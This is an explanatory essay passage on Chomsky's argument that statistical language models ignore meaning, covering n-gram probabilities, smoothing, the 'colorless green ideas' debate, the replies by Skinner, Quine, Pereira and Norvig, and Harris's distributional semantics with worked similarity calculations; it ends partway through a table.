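# Chomsky's critique that statistical language models ignore meaning, and the replies to it

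## Statistical language models and the different things meant by "meaning"

Noam Chomsky, the American linguist whose theory of grammar transformed his field in the late 1950s, has argued since that decade that models based on the statistics of text miss what matters about language. A statistical language model uses a body of text to estimate the probability of each possible next word, or of a whole string of words. The systems behind today's chatbots are very large models of this kind. People often summarize Chomsky's criticism as the claim that these models "ignore meaning". Researchers dispute this claim partly because the models have changed. The computer scientist Peter Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, complains that Chomsky dismisses every probabilistic model because of the shortcomings of a single type that was already fifty years old. Researchers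 also dispute the claim because "meaning" has several senses, and a model might lack meaning in one sense but capture a good deal of it in another. Two people can therefore argue over whether models "ignore meaning" without disagreeing about any fact.

### Counting word pairs

The simplest statistical language models count words. An n-gram model predicts each word from the one, two or few words before it: a bigram model looks back one word, a trigram model two. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, demonstrate the method on a corpus (a body of text) of three sentences:

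- I am Sam
- Sam I am
- I do not like green eggs and ham

Put a marker, START, before each sentence and another, END, after it, so that the counts also cover how sentences begin and where they stop. The probability of a word, given the word before it, is then the number of times the pair occurs divided by the number of times the earlier word occurs:

P(word | previous word) = count(previous word, word) / count(previous word)

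"I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so P(am | I) = 2/3. Two of the three sentences open with "I", so P(I | START) is also 2/3. "Am" occurs twice, once before "Sam" and once at the end of a sentence, which makes P(Sam | am) = 1/2, and in the same way P(END | Sam) = 1/2. Multiplying along the sentence gives the probability of the whole:

P(I am Sam) = 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9

Strictly, each factor should be the probability of a word given everything before it. These probabilities can't be estimated by counting, because most long strings of words occur once or never, even on the entire web. The bigram model therefore uses only the previous word, a simplification known as the Markov assumption. Even this small model does more than store its corpus. It gives the sentence "I am", which is not one of the three in the corpus, a probability of 2/9, twice that of "I am Sam".

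The sentence "I do not like ham" is ordinary English, and every word in it is in the corpus, but "ham" never directly follows "like" there. So P(ham | like) = 0/1 = 0, which makes the probability of the whole sentence zero. A bigger corpus does not fix this. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, counting repeats, and have a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 844 million possible pairs. At most about one in a thousand of those pairs can occur in the works.

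Smoothing removes the zeros by moving some probability from pairs that occurred to pairs that did not. The crudest method, add-one smoothing, adds 1 to the count of every pair, and adds V, the number of different items that can come next, to the bottom of the fraction so that the probabilities still sum to 1:

P(word | previous word) = (count(previous word, word) + 1) / (count(previous word) + V)

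V is 11 here, for ten different words plus END. "Ham" after "like" now has probability (0 + 1) / (1 + 11) = 1/12, and the sentence becomes possible:

P(I do not like ham) = 3/14 × 2/14 × 2/12 × 2/12 × 1/12 × 2/12 ≈ 0.000012

The same words in reverse, "ham like not do I", contain no word pair that appears in the corpus, and their probability is 48 times smaller. Chomsky's best-known example, from 1957, likewise compares "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with its reversal.

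But add-one smoothing distorts the probabilities of word pairs that did occur. The probability of "I am Sam" drops from 1/9 to about 1/920, because so much of the total goes to pairs that never occurred. Jurafsky and Martin find the same effect in 9,332 queries to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley, where smoothing cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26. They treat add-one as a teaching device, and practical n-gram models use methods that distort the probabilities less.

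Language models predict the next word better when they use more of the preceding words. The textbook measures this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words at each step. On text from the *Wall Street Journal*, after training on 38 million words, perplexity was 962 for a model that ignored context, 170 for a bigram model and 109 for a trigram model. But the number of probabilities a model needs grows very fast as the context gets longer. Norvig points out that with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a trigram model needs a quadrillion probabilities, and most of those three-word sequences will never appear in any text.

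### What changes in a large language model

The statistical models Chomsky considered in the 1950s were of this word-counting sort. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, partly credit his arguments with turning linguistics and artificial intelligence towards explicit symbolic rules, which dominated from about 1965 until the early 1990s. Speech-recognition researchers at IBM returned to n-grams in the 1970s, and neural networks later took over prediction.

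A large language model still fits the definition above, because it takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next word. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.) But it computes those probabilities with a neural network instead of a table of counts. The network is a long chain of simple calculations governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer based on the other tokens. Older systems gave each word one fixed vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a place to keep money. Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current models, weighs every other word in the passage when it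 processes a given word, so the vector changes with the context. That context can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, compared with one or two words for a bigram or trigram model.

Training begins with a stage called pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token of real text. The network computes probabilities for the next token, and the training program compares them with the token that actually came next, then shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Llama 3.1 405B, whose figures are public, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Predicting the next token is a simple task, but doing it well can depend on more than neighbouring words, because the right continuation of "The square root of 4 is" depends on arithmetic.

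Developers then train the model further, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. Instruction tuning repeats next-word training on instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference training, people, or sometimes another model, mark the better of two responses to the same request, and an algorithm makes that response more probable and the other less probable. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers on tasks that can be checked, such as mathematics problems.

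Most leading systems now learn from images too. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes one common method, in which a model trains on pictures with captions and learns to tell whether a given picture and text belong together. Pictures and words are then represented as vectors in the same space, where a photograph of a dog lies near the words that describe it. In a later post on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that since 2023 language models have more often been part of larger systems that use tools.

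Language models are repeatedly called "purely distributional" in this debate. A word's distribution is the set of contexts in which it occurs, and a purely distributional model learns from nothing else. The bigram model and a text-only model that has only been pretrained both fit this description exactly, although the pretrained model extracts far more from the contexts than pair counts. Instruction tuning changes little, since it adds more text and keeps the same objective. Preference training departs from the description because the model learns from someone's judgment of a whole response instead of from which word came next. Training that rewards correct answers departs from it even further.

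Images are a less clear case. They add something other than words, but Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that training still relies on what occurs together, now across pictures and text. The claim that language models are purely distributional may therefore be true of GPT-3 in 2020 but false of the assistant on a present-day phone.

### Five senses of "meaning"

One sentence can illustrate all the relevant senses of "meaning". Millière and Buckner imagine a language model that writes a paragraph about a chief executive's retirement and ends it with "She left the company in a strong position."

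Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or things in the world it stands for. "She" refers to the retiring executive, "the company" to a particular firm, and "Paris" to a city in France. Reference is narrower than meaning in the everyday sense. As *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) uses the terms, whatever refers also has meaning, but many meaningful expressions refer to nothing. The word "in", for example, has a meaning but does not stand for any object.

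Whatever connects symbols to the things they are about goes by the name of grounding. Perception might do it, or action, or a word's history of use in a community. The term causes a good deal of confusion, and Coelho Mollo and Millière count five different uses of it. Applied to "the company", they come out as follows:

- referential grounding ties the phrase to the firm itself;
- sensorimotor grounding ties it to stored sights, sounds and movements, such as the look of the firm's front door;
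- relational grounding ties it to other words, such as "employer" and "shareholders";
- communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they are talking about the same firm, as when one of them asks "which company?";
- epistemic grounding ties the phrase to an entry in a store of information, such as a business register.

In their view, only referential grounding bears directly on whether a machine's words are about anything. Below, "grounding" on its own means referential grounding.

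One sense of "meaning" is truth and entailment, or what would have to be the case for a sentence to be true and what follows from it. A reader can work out both for "She left the company in a strong position" without knowing who "she" is. One sentence entails another when the second must be true if the first is. This sentence entails "She left the company". It does not entail that the board dismissed her or that she had founded the firm, though either might be true. Whether it entails that the company was doing well depends on how one reads the sentence.

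People also use "meaning" for the set of interpretations a string of words can have. The example can mean that the company was in a strong position when she left, or that she was. It cannot mean that the company left her in a strong position, although that would be a sensible thing to report about a retiring executive, and the string contains all the words needed to say it. This pattern, in which a string has certain interpretations but lacks others that would make equally good sense, is called constrained ambiguity.

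Philosophers distinguish the interpretations a string allows from speaker meaning, the interpretation a speaker has in mind on a given occasion. Millière and Buckner chose the sentence to raise the question of whether there is any fact about which of its two readings a machine meant. Some critics of language models define meaning itself through speakers' intentions. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, for instance, treat it as the relation between an expression and what somebody uses it to communicate.

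"Meaning" can also refer to the role that words play in thought and use. A competent reader connects "left" with "resigned" and "departed", expects that somebody has taken over the executive's job, and can paraphrase the sentence or translate it into French. According to a family of theories called conceptual role semantics, such connections make up all or a large part of a word's meaning. The philosopher Diego Marconi made a related distinction between inferential competence, the ability to move correctly from words to other words, and referential competence, the ability to apply words to things. A person can have one without the other. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) gives the example of someone who knows something of the meaning of "aardvark" but could not pick one out.

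Entailment and conceptual role overlap because both concern what follows from what. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, whether or not anyone is thinking about them. A word's conceptual role, by contrast, is the part it actually plays in how people think and talk.

In this debate, "meaning" can also refer to the significance of a behaviour for a scientist who wants to explain it, which is separate from the meanings of words. *Technology Review* reported in 2011 that Chomsky had derided researchers who use statistics to imitate some behaviour and "don't try to understand the meaning of that behavior". For example, a program might predict very well how often people will write "She left the company in a strong position", while its builder still can't explain why English speakers find two readings in it and not a third. Language Log's *Keynote Panel*,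 a transcript of the event, shows that in the answer behind the report Chomsky spoke of "approximating unanalyzed data" and did not use the word "meaning".

The sense a critic has in mind settles what would count as a reply. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make the point about the well-known description of language models as "stochastic parrots", devices that string words together without regard to what they mean. That argument, they write, works only on a conception of meaning tied to reference and speakers' intentions, and other conceptions are available. The versions of the critique line up with the senses like this:

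| Sense of "meaning" | Version of the critique that uses it |
|---|---|
| What the words refer to | Text alone cannot connect words to things. This is mostly other people's argument, since Chomsky denies that words refer to things in the way it assumes. |
| What would make the sentence true, and what it entails | Probability is not sense: how likely a string is leaves open what would make it true and what follows from it. |
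| Which interpretations the string allows | A model of word strings does not settle which readings a sentence has and which it lacks. |
| The role of the words in thought and use | The contexts in which a word turns up do not amount to the part it plays in thinking. |
| The significance of a behaviour to a scientist | Prediction is not explanation. |

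## Probability, grammaticality and sense: Chomsky's arguments from 1957 to 1969

The criticism that probability is not the same as meaning goes back to three texts that Chomsky published between 1957 and 1969. He had a different opponent in each, and in the best known he argued for less attention to meaning rather than more.

### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the short book that established his approach, Chomsky gives a grammar the job of generating every grammatical sentence of a language and no ungrammatical string. That raises the question of what makes a string grammatical. One tempting answer is that grammatical strings are the meaningful ones. Another is that they are the ones statistically closest to the English people actually produce. Chomsky uses the same two strings against both answers:

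- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless

Chomsky argues that being grammatical can't be the same as being meaningful. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, yet any speaker of English can tell that only the first is grammatical. He adds pairs that involve no nonsense. He sees no semantic reason to prefer "have you a book on modern music?" to "read you a book on modern music?", or "the book seems interesting" to "the child seems sleeping", but English allows only the first of each pair.

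The argument against statistics has more steps:

1. Neither string, nor any part of either, has ever occurred in English discourse.
2. A statistical model judges strings by what has occurred, so it must rule out both on the same grounds, as equally "remote" from English.
3. The first string is grammatical and the second is not.
4. So being grammatical is not the same as being statistically close to English.

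Chomsky supports the third step with more than intuition. English speakers read the first string aloud with the intonation of a normal sentence, but they read the second as a list, with a falling tone on each word. They also learn and remember the first more easily. Similarly, a person may never have heard either "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", yet knows at once which of them fits. Chomsky rejects the reply that somebody might utter the first string in a far-fetched context while nobody would ever utter the second, because a theory of grammar has to explain that difference.

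Chomsky concludes that grammar is "autonomous and independent of meaning". In his view, probabilistic models give no special insight into some of the central questions about syntax. He writes that semantics and statistics are both interesting, but that neither bears directly on which strings are grammatical. People who cite "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as proof that statistical models ignore meaning therefore misread the example. Chomsky chose the sentence because it is grammatical but makes no sense, and he wanted a theory of grammar that would accept it.

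He also makes the broader claim that if all strings of a given length were ranked by how closely they approximate English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be "scattered throughout the list". This claim needs separate evidence. In a footnote, Chomsky does not rule out a subtler relation between statistics and syntax, but he says he knows of no proposal without obvious flaws.

### Whether a statistical model can rank the two strings

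The usual reply is that the second step is false. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that it assumes a model must give zero probability to anything absent from its training data. Smoothing avoids this by giving unseen events a nonzero probability. In 1953, four years before Chomsky's book, I. J. Good published a smoothing method that he and Alan Turing had devised.

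Smoothing alone is not enough, however. If Chomsky's first step is true, none of the word pairs has ever occurred and no sentence has begun or ended with "colorless" or "furiously". In the bigram model with add-one smoothing, each factor in the product is then 1 divided by (count of the previous word + V). Both strings contain the same five words, and each word is the previous word once, so the two products have the same factors in a different order. The model therefore gives both strings exactly the same probability, as Chomsky said it would. To give them different probabilities, a model needs either some relevant pairs that did occur or some way to generalize from one word to similar words.

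Pereira's model generalizes. It sorts words into hidden classes, written c, and predicts the next word by way of the class:

P(next word | word) = sum over all classes c of P(c | word) × P(next word | c)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "green" belongs with probability 0.9 to a class of words after which "ideas" has probability 0.001. Then "ideas" follows "green" with probability at least 0.0009, even if nobody has ever written the pair, because other words in the class have come before words like "ideas". If "ideas" belongs almost entirely to a class after which "green" has probability 0.00001, the reversed pair is about 90 times less probable.

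With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and the 16 classes that Pereira used, the model also has only about 3.2 million probabilities to estimate, while a table of word pairs has 10 billion.

Pereira trained the model on newspaper text without telling it which words are adjectives. He used expectation-maximization, which starts with a guess at the class probabilities, uses them to calculate how probable each class is for every word pair in the text, and then re-estimates the class probabilities from the results. The last two steps repeat until the numbers settle. The trained model makes "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal, which is an average factor of only about eleven at each of the five word positions.

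By 2000 Chomsky's sentence was famous and might have appeared in the newspapers. To rule that out, Norvig repeated the test for *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* with books published from 1800 to 1954. His model was cruder, with add-one smoothing and no word classes, but it still made the first string about 10,000 times as probable. The test works because Chomsky's first step is also too strong. Norvig found that neither whole string seems to have appeared in print before 1955, but that every two-word part had.

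These calculations refute the claim that a statistical model must treat the two strings alike. They do not show that such models can distinguish grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones in general, and Chomsky's footnote contains a counterexample to models of this size. Every pair of adjacent words in "The man who fixed the windows are here" is ordinary, including "windows are" and "are here". The error is that "are" does not agree with "man", and a speaker can put any number of words between the two.

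The next chapter of the book generalizes this into an argument against any device that produces sentences word by word from a finite number of internal states. English can put a whole sentence between "if" and "then", another between "either" and "or" inside that one, and so on without limit, and the device would have to keep track of every open pair. Norvig accepts the argument, but only against models that look back a fixed number of words, which later probabilistic models need not do. Large language models have a far longer context, so the distance between "man" and "are" is no obstacle in practice.

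People do not depend on pair counts either. Reali, Dale and Christiansen (2005), in *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited*, taught volunteers an artificial grammar and found that they could recognize grammatical sequences whose word pairs had never occurred in training. Chomsky was right that people can judge a sentence without having met its word pairs before, but Pereira's classes show that a statistical learner can do so too.

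### Skinner and the probability of a response

Two years after *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky criticized B. F. Skinner's probabilistic account of speech for losing meaning. Skinner, a psychologist, had trained rats to press a bar for food and wanted to explain human speech in the same terms. In Skinner's terms, a stimulus "controls" a response if its presence makes the response more probable, and the "strength" of a response is the probability that it occurs. He hoped to predict what people say from their surroundings and their history of rewards, with very little reference to what goes on inside them.

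Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, argues that terms such as "stimulus" and "response" are clear in the laboratory, where the experimenter chooses the light that signals food and counts the presses of the bar. Used that strictly, they cover almost nothing that people say, and if they are used loosely enough to cover everything, they predict nothing. Skinner's example of stimulus control is a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch", supposedly under the control of subtle properties of the picture. Chomsky objects that the person might equally have said "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?", and Skinner could only credit each remark to some other property of the painting. The stimulus can't be used to predict the remark because, as Chomsky writes, "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response".

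Chomsky then argues that Skinner's loosened terms are new names for the traditional concepts of meaning. Skinner had called reference "simply the probability" that a speaker will produce a certain response in the presence of a stimulus with certain properties. Chomsky replies that he has often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever being stimulated by the corresponding objects, and that people are not more likely to say someone's full name because that person is standing in front of them.

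Response strength is no better as a measure of belief or admiration. Murmuring "Beautiful" after a long silence may impress a painting's owner as much as shrieking it at once, though by Skinner's measures the murmur is a very weak response. Skinner also described confirming a scientific claim as raising its probability. Chomsky remarks that, read literally, this means one could confirm a theory by pointing machine guns at a crowd and ordering people to shout it.

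Skinner's new terms also blur the traditional distinction between reference and meaning. "Vertebrate" and "creature with a heart" apparently pick out the same animals, but one term concerns having a spine and the other having a heart, so philosophers traditionally say that they have the same reference and different meanings. Skinner uses "stimulus control" for both relations. Chomsky does not regard the traditional account as finished, since nobody has a good way to decide when two terms pick out the same property, but he objects that Skinner has the same problem and hides it.

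Part of this carries over to language models. The objection that the stimulus can be identified only after hearing the response does not, because a model that predicts the next word from the preceding text has a context fixed before the word appears, and its builders can measure its errors. But the point about reference applies however well the model predicts, because the probability of "Moscow" after or near certain words is a different fact from its being the name of a city.

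### Quine and the "useless" probability of a sentence

Chomsky explained in 1967 that he had meant the review as a critique of a whole tradition, which he by then preferred to call empiricist. The philosopher W. V. Quine belonged to it. In 1960 Quine had described a person's theories as a fabric of sentences tied to one another and to non-verbal stimuli by conditioned response, and a language as a set of dispositions to speak and respond. In his reply to Quine, printed in 1969, Chomsky called the "probability of a sentence" an "entirely useless" notion, and computational linguists have held that remark against him ever since.

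The surrounding passage, which Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, quotes in part, has roughly this form:

1. If a language is a set of dispositions to speak, one should be able to represent it as a set of probabilities of utterances in various circumstances.
2. The probability that Chomsky will produce some given sentence of English is, as far as anyone could observe, the same as the probability that he will produce a given sentence of Japanese.
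3. So such probabilities do not capture what it is to know a language.

The third step relies on a fact the quotation leaves unstated, that Chomsky speaks English and not Japanese. He is so unlikely to say any particular sentence, in English or Japanese, that observation could not show which was more probable.

Quine was puzzled that Chomsky mentioned circumstances and then ignored them. He replied that solubility would be a useless concept if it meant the probability that something dissolves whether or not it is in water. By dispositions he meant how a speaker would respond in a particular situation, where somebody offers him a sentence and notes whether he assents, dissents, hesitates or finds it bizarre. Those responses would distinguish the English sentences from the Japanese ones.

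This reply answers Chomsky's objection, and his older one against Skinner, because the questioner chooses the sentence and the surroundings before the speaker answers. But it works best for sentences such as "This is a rabbit", which a speaker can judge true or false by looking. Quine says that agreement in such responses falls far short of the general notion of two expressions having the same meaning.

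Norvig quotes the remark without this context and takes Chomsky's main argument to be that every new sentence must have probability zero. He replies that smoothing gives new sentences a probability above zero. That answers the objection about zero probability, but Chomsky was writing about the probability that a person will say something, as a measure of what the person knows. A language model gives the probability of a word after other words. This is closer to Quine's example of solubility, which is defined by what happens in water, than to the probability of saying something regardless of circumstances. The 1969 argument therefore does little to undermine language models, and their success does not show that Chomsky was wrong about Quine.

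### One number for several faults

The calculations by Pereira and Norvig do not weaken Chomsky's broader claim of 1957, that grammatical and ungrammatical strings are scattered through any ranking by probability. Norvig counts it as an advantage of statistical models that they can rate both of Chomsky's strings far below a sensible sentence such as "Effective green products sell well". Chomsky's theory cannot make that distinction, because it only sorts strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. But a low probability alone does not show whether a string is ungrammatical, senseless ("Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"), false ("Paris is the capital of Italy"), or just something people seldom have occasion to say ("Cordelia went to the store").

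In 2017 Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin explored whether a theory of grammar could still be based on the probability of word strings. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues replied in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (2018) that the proposed models miss phenomena that existing syntactic theories capture, and that supporters of the models must therefore either accept the loss or change the models.

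Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give the most careful account so far of what the number contains. They treat a string as the outcome of two hidden facts: which message the speaker wanted to convey, and whether the speaker made a grammatical error in conveying it. The probability of a string s is then

P(s) = sum over messages m, with and without error, of P(s | m, error or not) × P(error or not | m) × P(m)

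Suppose that errors have a small probability ε and that K different errors are equally likely. If nearly all the probability of two strings comes from the same message m, the correct sentence has a probability of about P(m) × (1 − ε), and the version with one particular error has about P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε/K. The ratio between them is K/ε, which does not depend on P(m). If, for illustration, ε is 1 in 100 and K is 100, the correct sentence is 10,000 times as probable as the faulty one, whether the message is ordinary or absurd. But a correct sentence whose message is more than 10,000 times rarer than another will be less probable than the faulty version of that other message. A list of strings ranked by probability will therefore mix grammatical and ungrammatical ones, as Chomsky predicted.

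For example, GPT-2, a 2019 language model, assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", though only the second is grammatical. People talk about one moon far more often than about several.

Hu and colleagues tested the account on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. When the two sentences in a pair differed in little except grammar, their probabilities were correlated, as expected if both depend mostly on the message. The correlation was weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. The difference in probability within a pair also correlated with the difference in how acceptable people rated the two sentences.

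They then pooled the English sentences and scored them with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B, using raw probability and several versions corrected for length or word frequency. They measured separation as the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where 0.5 is guessing. No score exceeded 0.75. Within matched pairs, the models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time. These two figures are on the same scale and are closer than the paper's contrast between "poor" separation and "high" accuracy suggests. However, 0.75 is an upper limit, and raw probability did worse than the scores corrected for length.

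Raw probability could never completely separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so if an ungrammatical string has a probability of one in a billion, at most a billion strings can be at least as probable. There are infinitely many grammatical sentences, so all but a finite number of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical one.

Evelina Leivada and colleagues take the lack of a dividing line as evidence against the models, since people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another. Hu and colleagues convincingly explain why no such line should be expected in the probabilities, but their explanation does not show that a model can judge a single sentence. Evidence of that ability would have to come from something other than the probability of the string.

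*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes an experiment with probes, small models trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a sentence is grammatical. Because a probe might pick up probability instead, the researchers fit some probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, then test them on new sentences. A probe's accuracy should fall to chance if it depends on probability, but should drop little or not at all if it depends on grammaticality.

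### Asking a chatbot for nonsense

All this concerns grammar. Whether language models distinguish senseless sentences from merely unusual ones is a separate question, which one exchange over Chomsky's sentence addressed directly. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for sentences like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and offered the results as evidence against Chomsky's approach to language. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) examined those results in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, a reply to his whole case.

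Kodner and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences missed the point of the original. Every neighbouring pair of words in Chomsky's sentence clashes in meaning: nothing is both colorless and green, ideas have no colour and do not sleep, and nobody sleeps furiously. ChatGPT offered "blue glittery unicorns jump excitedly", which describes something that does not exist but is easy to picture. Its sentences also shared a template: a colour word, usually something like "glittery" or "shiny", a noun, a verb and an adverb. Kodner and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had confused rarity with senselessness. Piantadosi had noted that it does not readily produce wholly meaningless sentences, probably because such sentences are rare in its training text.

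The test is limited. It uses a handful of sentences from a chatbot that is now several generations old, and it examines what the chatbot wrote on request, which may differ from what it could tell apart. Training on people's preferences for helpful answers also encourages a system to write sentences that make sense.

The critics ran into the same difficulty. They allowed that "clouds dream" might be senseless, then noted that it gets more than a hundred thousand hits on Google, whereas phrases such as "crowded empty plywood" do not. Hits measure how often people have written a phrase, and by the critics' own argument that can't show whether the phrase makes sense.

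## Distribution as a theory of word meaning

The probability of a sentence is a single number, but a body of text also shows which words occur in the same surroundings. The oldest answer to the charge that statistics ignore meaning is that these surroundings carry a word's meaning. The American linguist Zellig Harris, who had taught Chomsky at the University of Pennsylvania, published this idea in 1954, three years before Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures*.

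### Harris and the oculist

Harris belonged to a school of American linguists who kept meaning out of grammar on principle. According to Lenci and Sandu (2023), in *Logic and Linguistics in the Twentieth Century*, the school thought any appeal to meaning confused form with content. Accordingly, Harris sets out in *Distributional Structure* to describe a language entirely by where its parts occur. He defines an environment of a word as the other words around it in an utterance, each in its position.

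Harris thinks this is enough to settle questions that people usually answer by thinking about meaning, such as whether "persist" and "person" each have one component or two. Their meanings don't make the answer clear. But "per" also appears in "pertain", and "sist" in "consist" and "resist", so "persist" has two components. The parts of "person" don't recombine this way, so it has one.

A grammar can state that adjectives go with nouns, but not every adjective occurs with every noun. The usual explanation is that speakers choose the ones that make sense. Harris accepts this, but adds that these choices leave a pattern in the text that a linguist can measure: "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". For example, if people are asked to replace "oculist", an old word for an eye doctor, with any word they like in "I've had my eyes examined by the same oculist for twenty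 years", they will often say "eye-doctor" and hardly ever "lawyer". People are not asked about meaning, and it does not matter that the sentence with "lawyer" might be true of somebody.

Harris calls two words synonyms if their environments are almost identical, apart from sentences that contain both, such as "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name". If they share only some environments, they differ in meaning by an amount that roughly corresponds to the difference in their environments. If they share none, they belong to different grammatical classes.

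Harris claims less than later writers often credit him with. He denies that there is a separately known structure of meanings which the structure of language matches piece by piece. A person can have an idea that their language does not readily express, and their stock of meanings grows over the years while their language hardly changes. No one can list all the environments of a word or fully define its meaning from them. Nevin's *The work of Zellig Harris on meaning and information* disputes the common opposite misreading, that Harris wanted to do without meaning, and finds a lifelong concern with it in his writings.

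Computational linguists turned his remark into the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, so that one can study meaning through context. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren 2008) collects several versions of it. Herbert Rubenstein and John Goodenough wrote in 1965 that words similar in meaning occur in similar contexts, while Patrick Pantel wrote in 2005 that words in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings. These claims are converses, so either could be true without the other. A program that has only text needs Pantel's version, because it has to infer meanings from contexts.

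### Bar-Hillel's objection and Chomsky's reply

Harris took the pair "oculist" and "eye-doctor" from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician who did not believe anyone could establish distributional correlates for differences of meaning. In a 1954 objection to Harris, Bar-Hillel allowed that distribution might be enough to find the rules for building sentences out of words. But he argued that it could not supply the rules for logical relations between sentences, for instance that "Mary was seen by John" follows from "John saw Mary". For those he wanted linguists to borrow from formal logic, particularly from Rudolf Carnap, who had shown how to lay down rules of inference for artificial languages.

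The contexts in which words appear reflect both what follows from their meaning and what usually happens, which makes it difficult for a distributional theory to separate the two. For example, if a dry twig will be thrust into the fire, we can safely expect it to burn, and text that mentions one event will often mention the other. But "This dry twig will burn" does not follow from the meaning of "This dry twig will be thrust into the fire" in the way that a passive sentence follows from its active counterpart.

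Chomsky, then a doctoral student, replied in 1955. Despite his later views, he did not join in the criticism of Harris. Partee, in *The Beginnings of Formal Semantics*, describes the exchange as a dispute over logic, in which Chomsky argued that the logicians' artificial languages were too unlike natural ones for their methods to help linguists. He accepted that linguists could take an interest in meaning and inference, but objected that Carnap's rules assume what a linguist wants to find out. Carnap himself had said that whether a language's rules include only logical laws or physical laws as well is a matter of convention. In an artificial language, "Socrates is a biped" follows from "Socrates is a man" if the designer says so, but this does not show whether it follows in English. Chomsky did not think that asking speakers would settle such questions either, since ordinary people could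 hardly be relied on to recognize that "There are as many even integers as there are integers altogether" is a logical truth.

Chomsky was attacking the proposed remedy, so he left Bar-Hillel's point against distribution unanswered. The remedy later did better than Chomsky expected. From the late 1960s the logician Richard Montague and others applied logical methods to English sentences, and formal semantics grew out of their work.

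Chomsky's followers rejected distribution as an account of meaning. In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky had complained that people use "meaning" as a catch-all for whatever they understand least about language, and Lenci and Sandu count distributional theories among his targets. In 1963, Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor proposed an alternative that broke each sense of a word into components such as Human and Male, then combined them according to the sentence's grammatical structure. The philosopher David Lewis objected that translating the sentence into Latin would work just as well, because the components are only more symbols. The same objection applies to any theory that explains words by their relations to other words, including the distributional one.

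### From contexts to numbers

Turning Harris's idea into a calculation takes three steps: count, reweight and compare. Suppose that somebody counts, in a small body of text, how often each of four words occurs near each of six others. The counts here are invented:

| | the | eyes | glasses | fee | court | ripe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oculist | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
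| eye-doctor | 60 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| lawyer | 60 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| banana | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 240 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 400 |

Each row is now a vector of six numbers, and the usual measure of how alike two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them. One multiplies the vectors position by position, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two vectors:

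cosine(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

For lists without negative numbers, the result ranges from 0, when the words share no contexts, to 1, when their contexts occur in the same proportions. On the raw counts, "oculist" scores 0.98 with "eye-doctor", 0.84 with "lawyer" and 0.77 with "banana". The order is right, but the score for "banana" is surely too high. Nearly all the similarity comes from "the", which occurs near all of these words.

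Pointwise mutual information corrects for this. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI(word, context) = log₂ [ count(word, context) × grand total / (total for word × total for context) ]

For "the" beside "oculist" this is log₂(60 × 400 / (100 × 240)) = log₂ 1 = 0, so "the" drops out. For "eyes" beside "oculist" it is log₂(20 × 400 / (100 × 30)), or about 1.42. Pairs that never occur together would get minus infinity, and the usual practice is to replace any score below zero with zero. That leaves:

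| | the | eyes | glasses | fee | court | ripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oculist | 0 | 1.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| eye-doctor | 0 | 0.42 | 1.42 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| lawyer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 2 | 0 |
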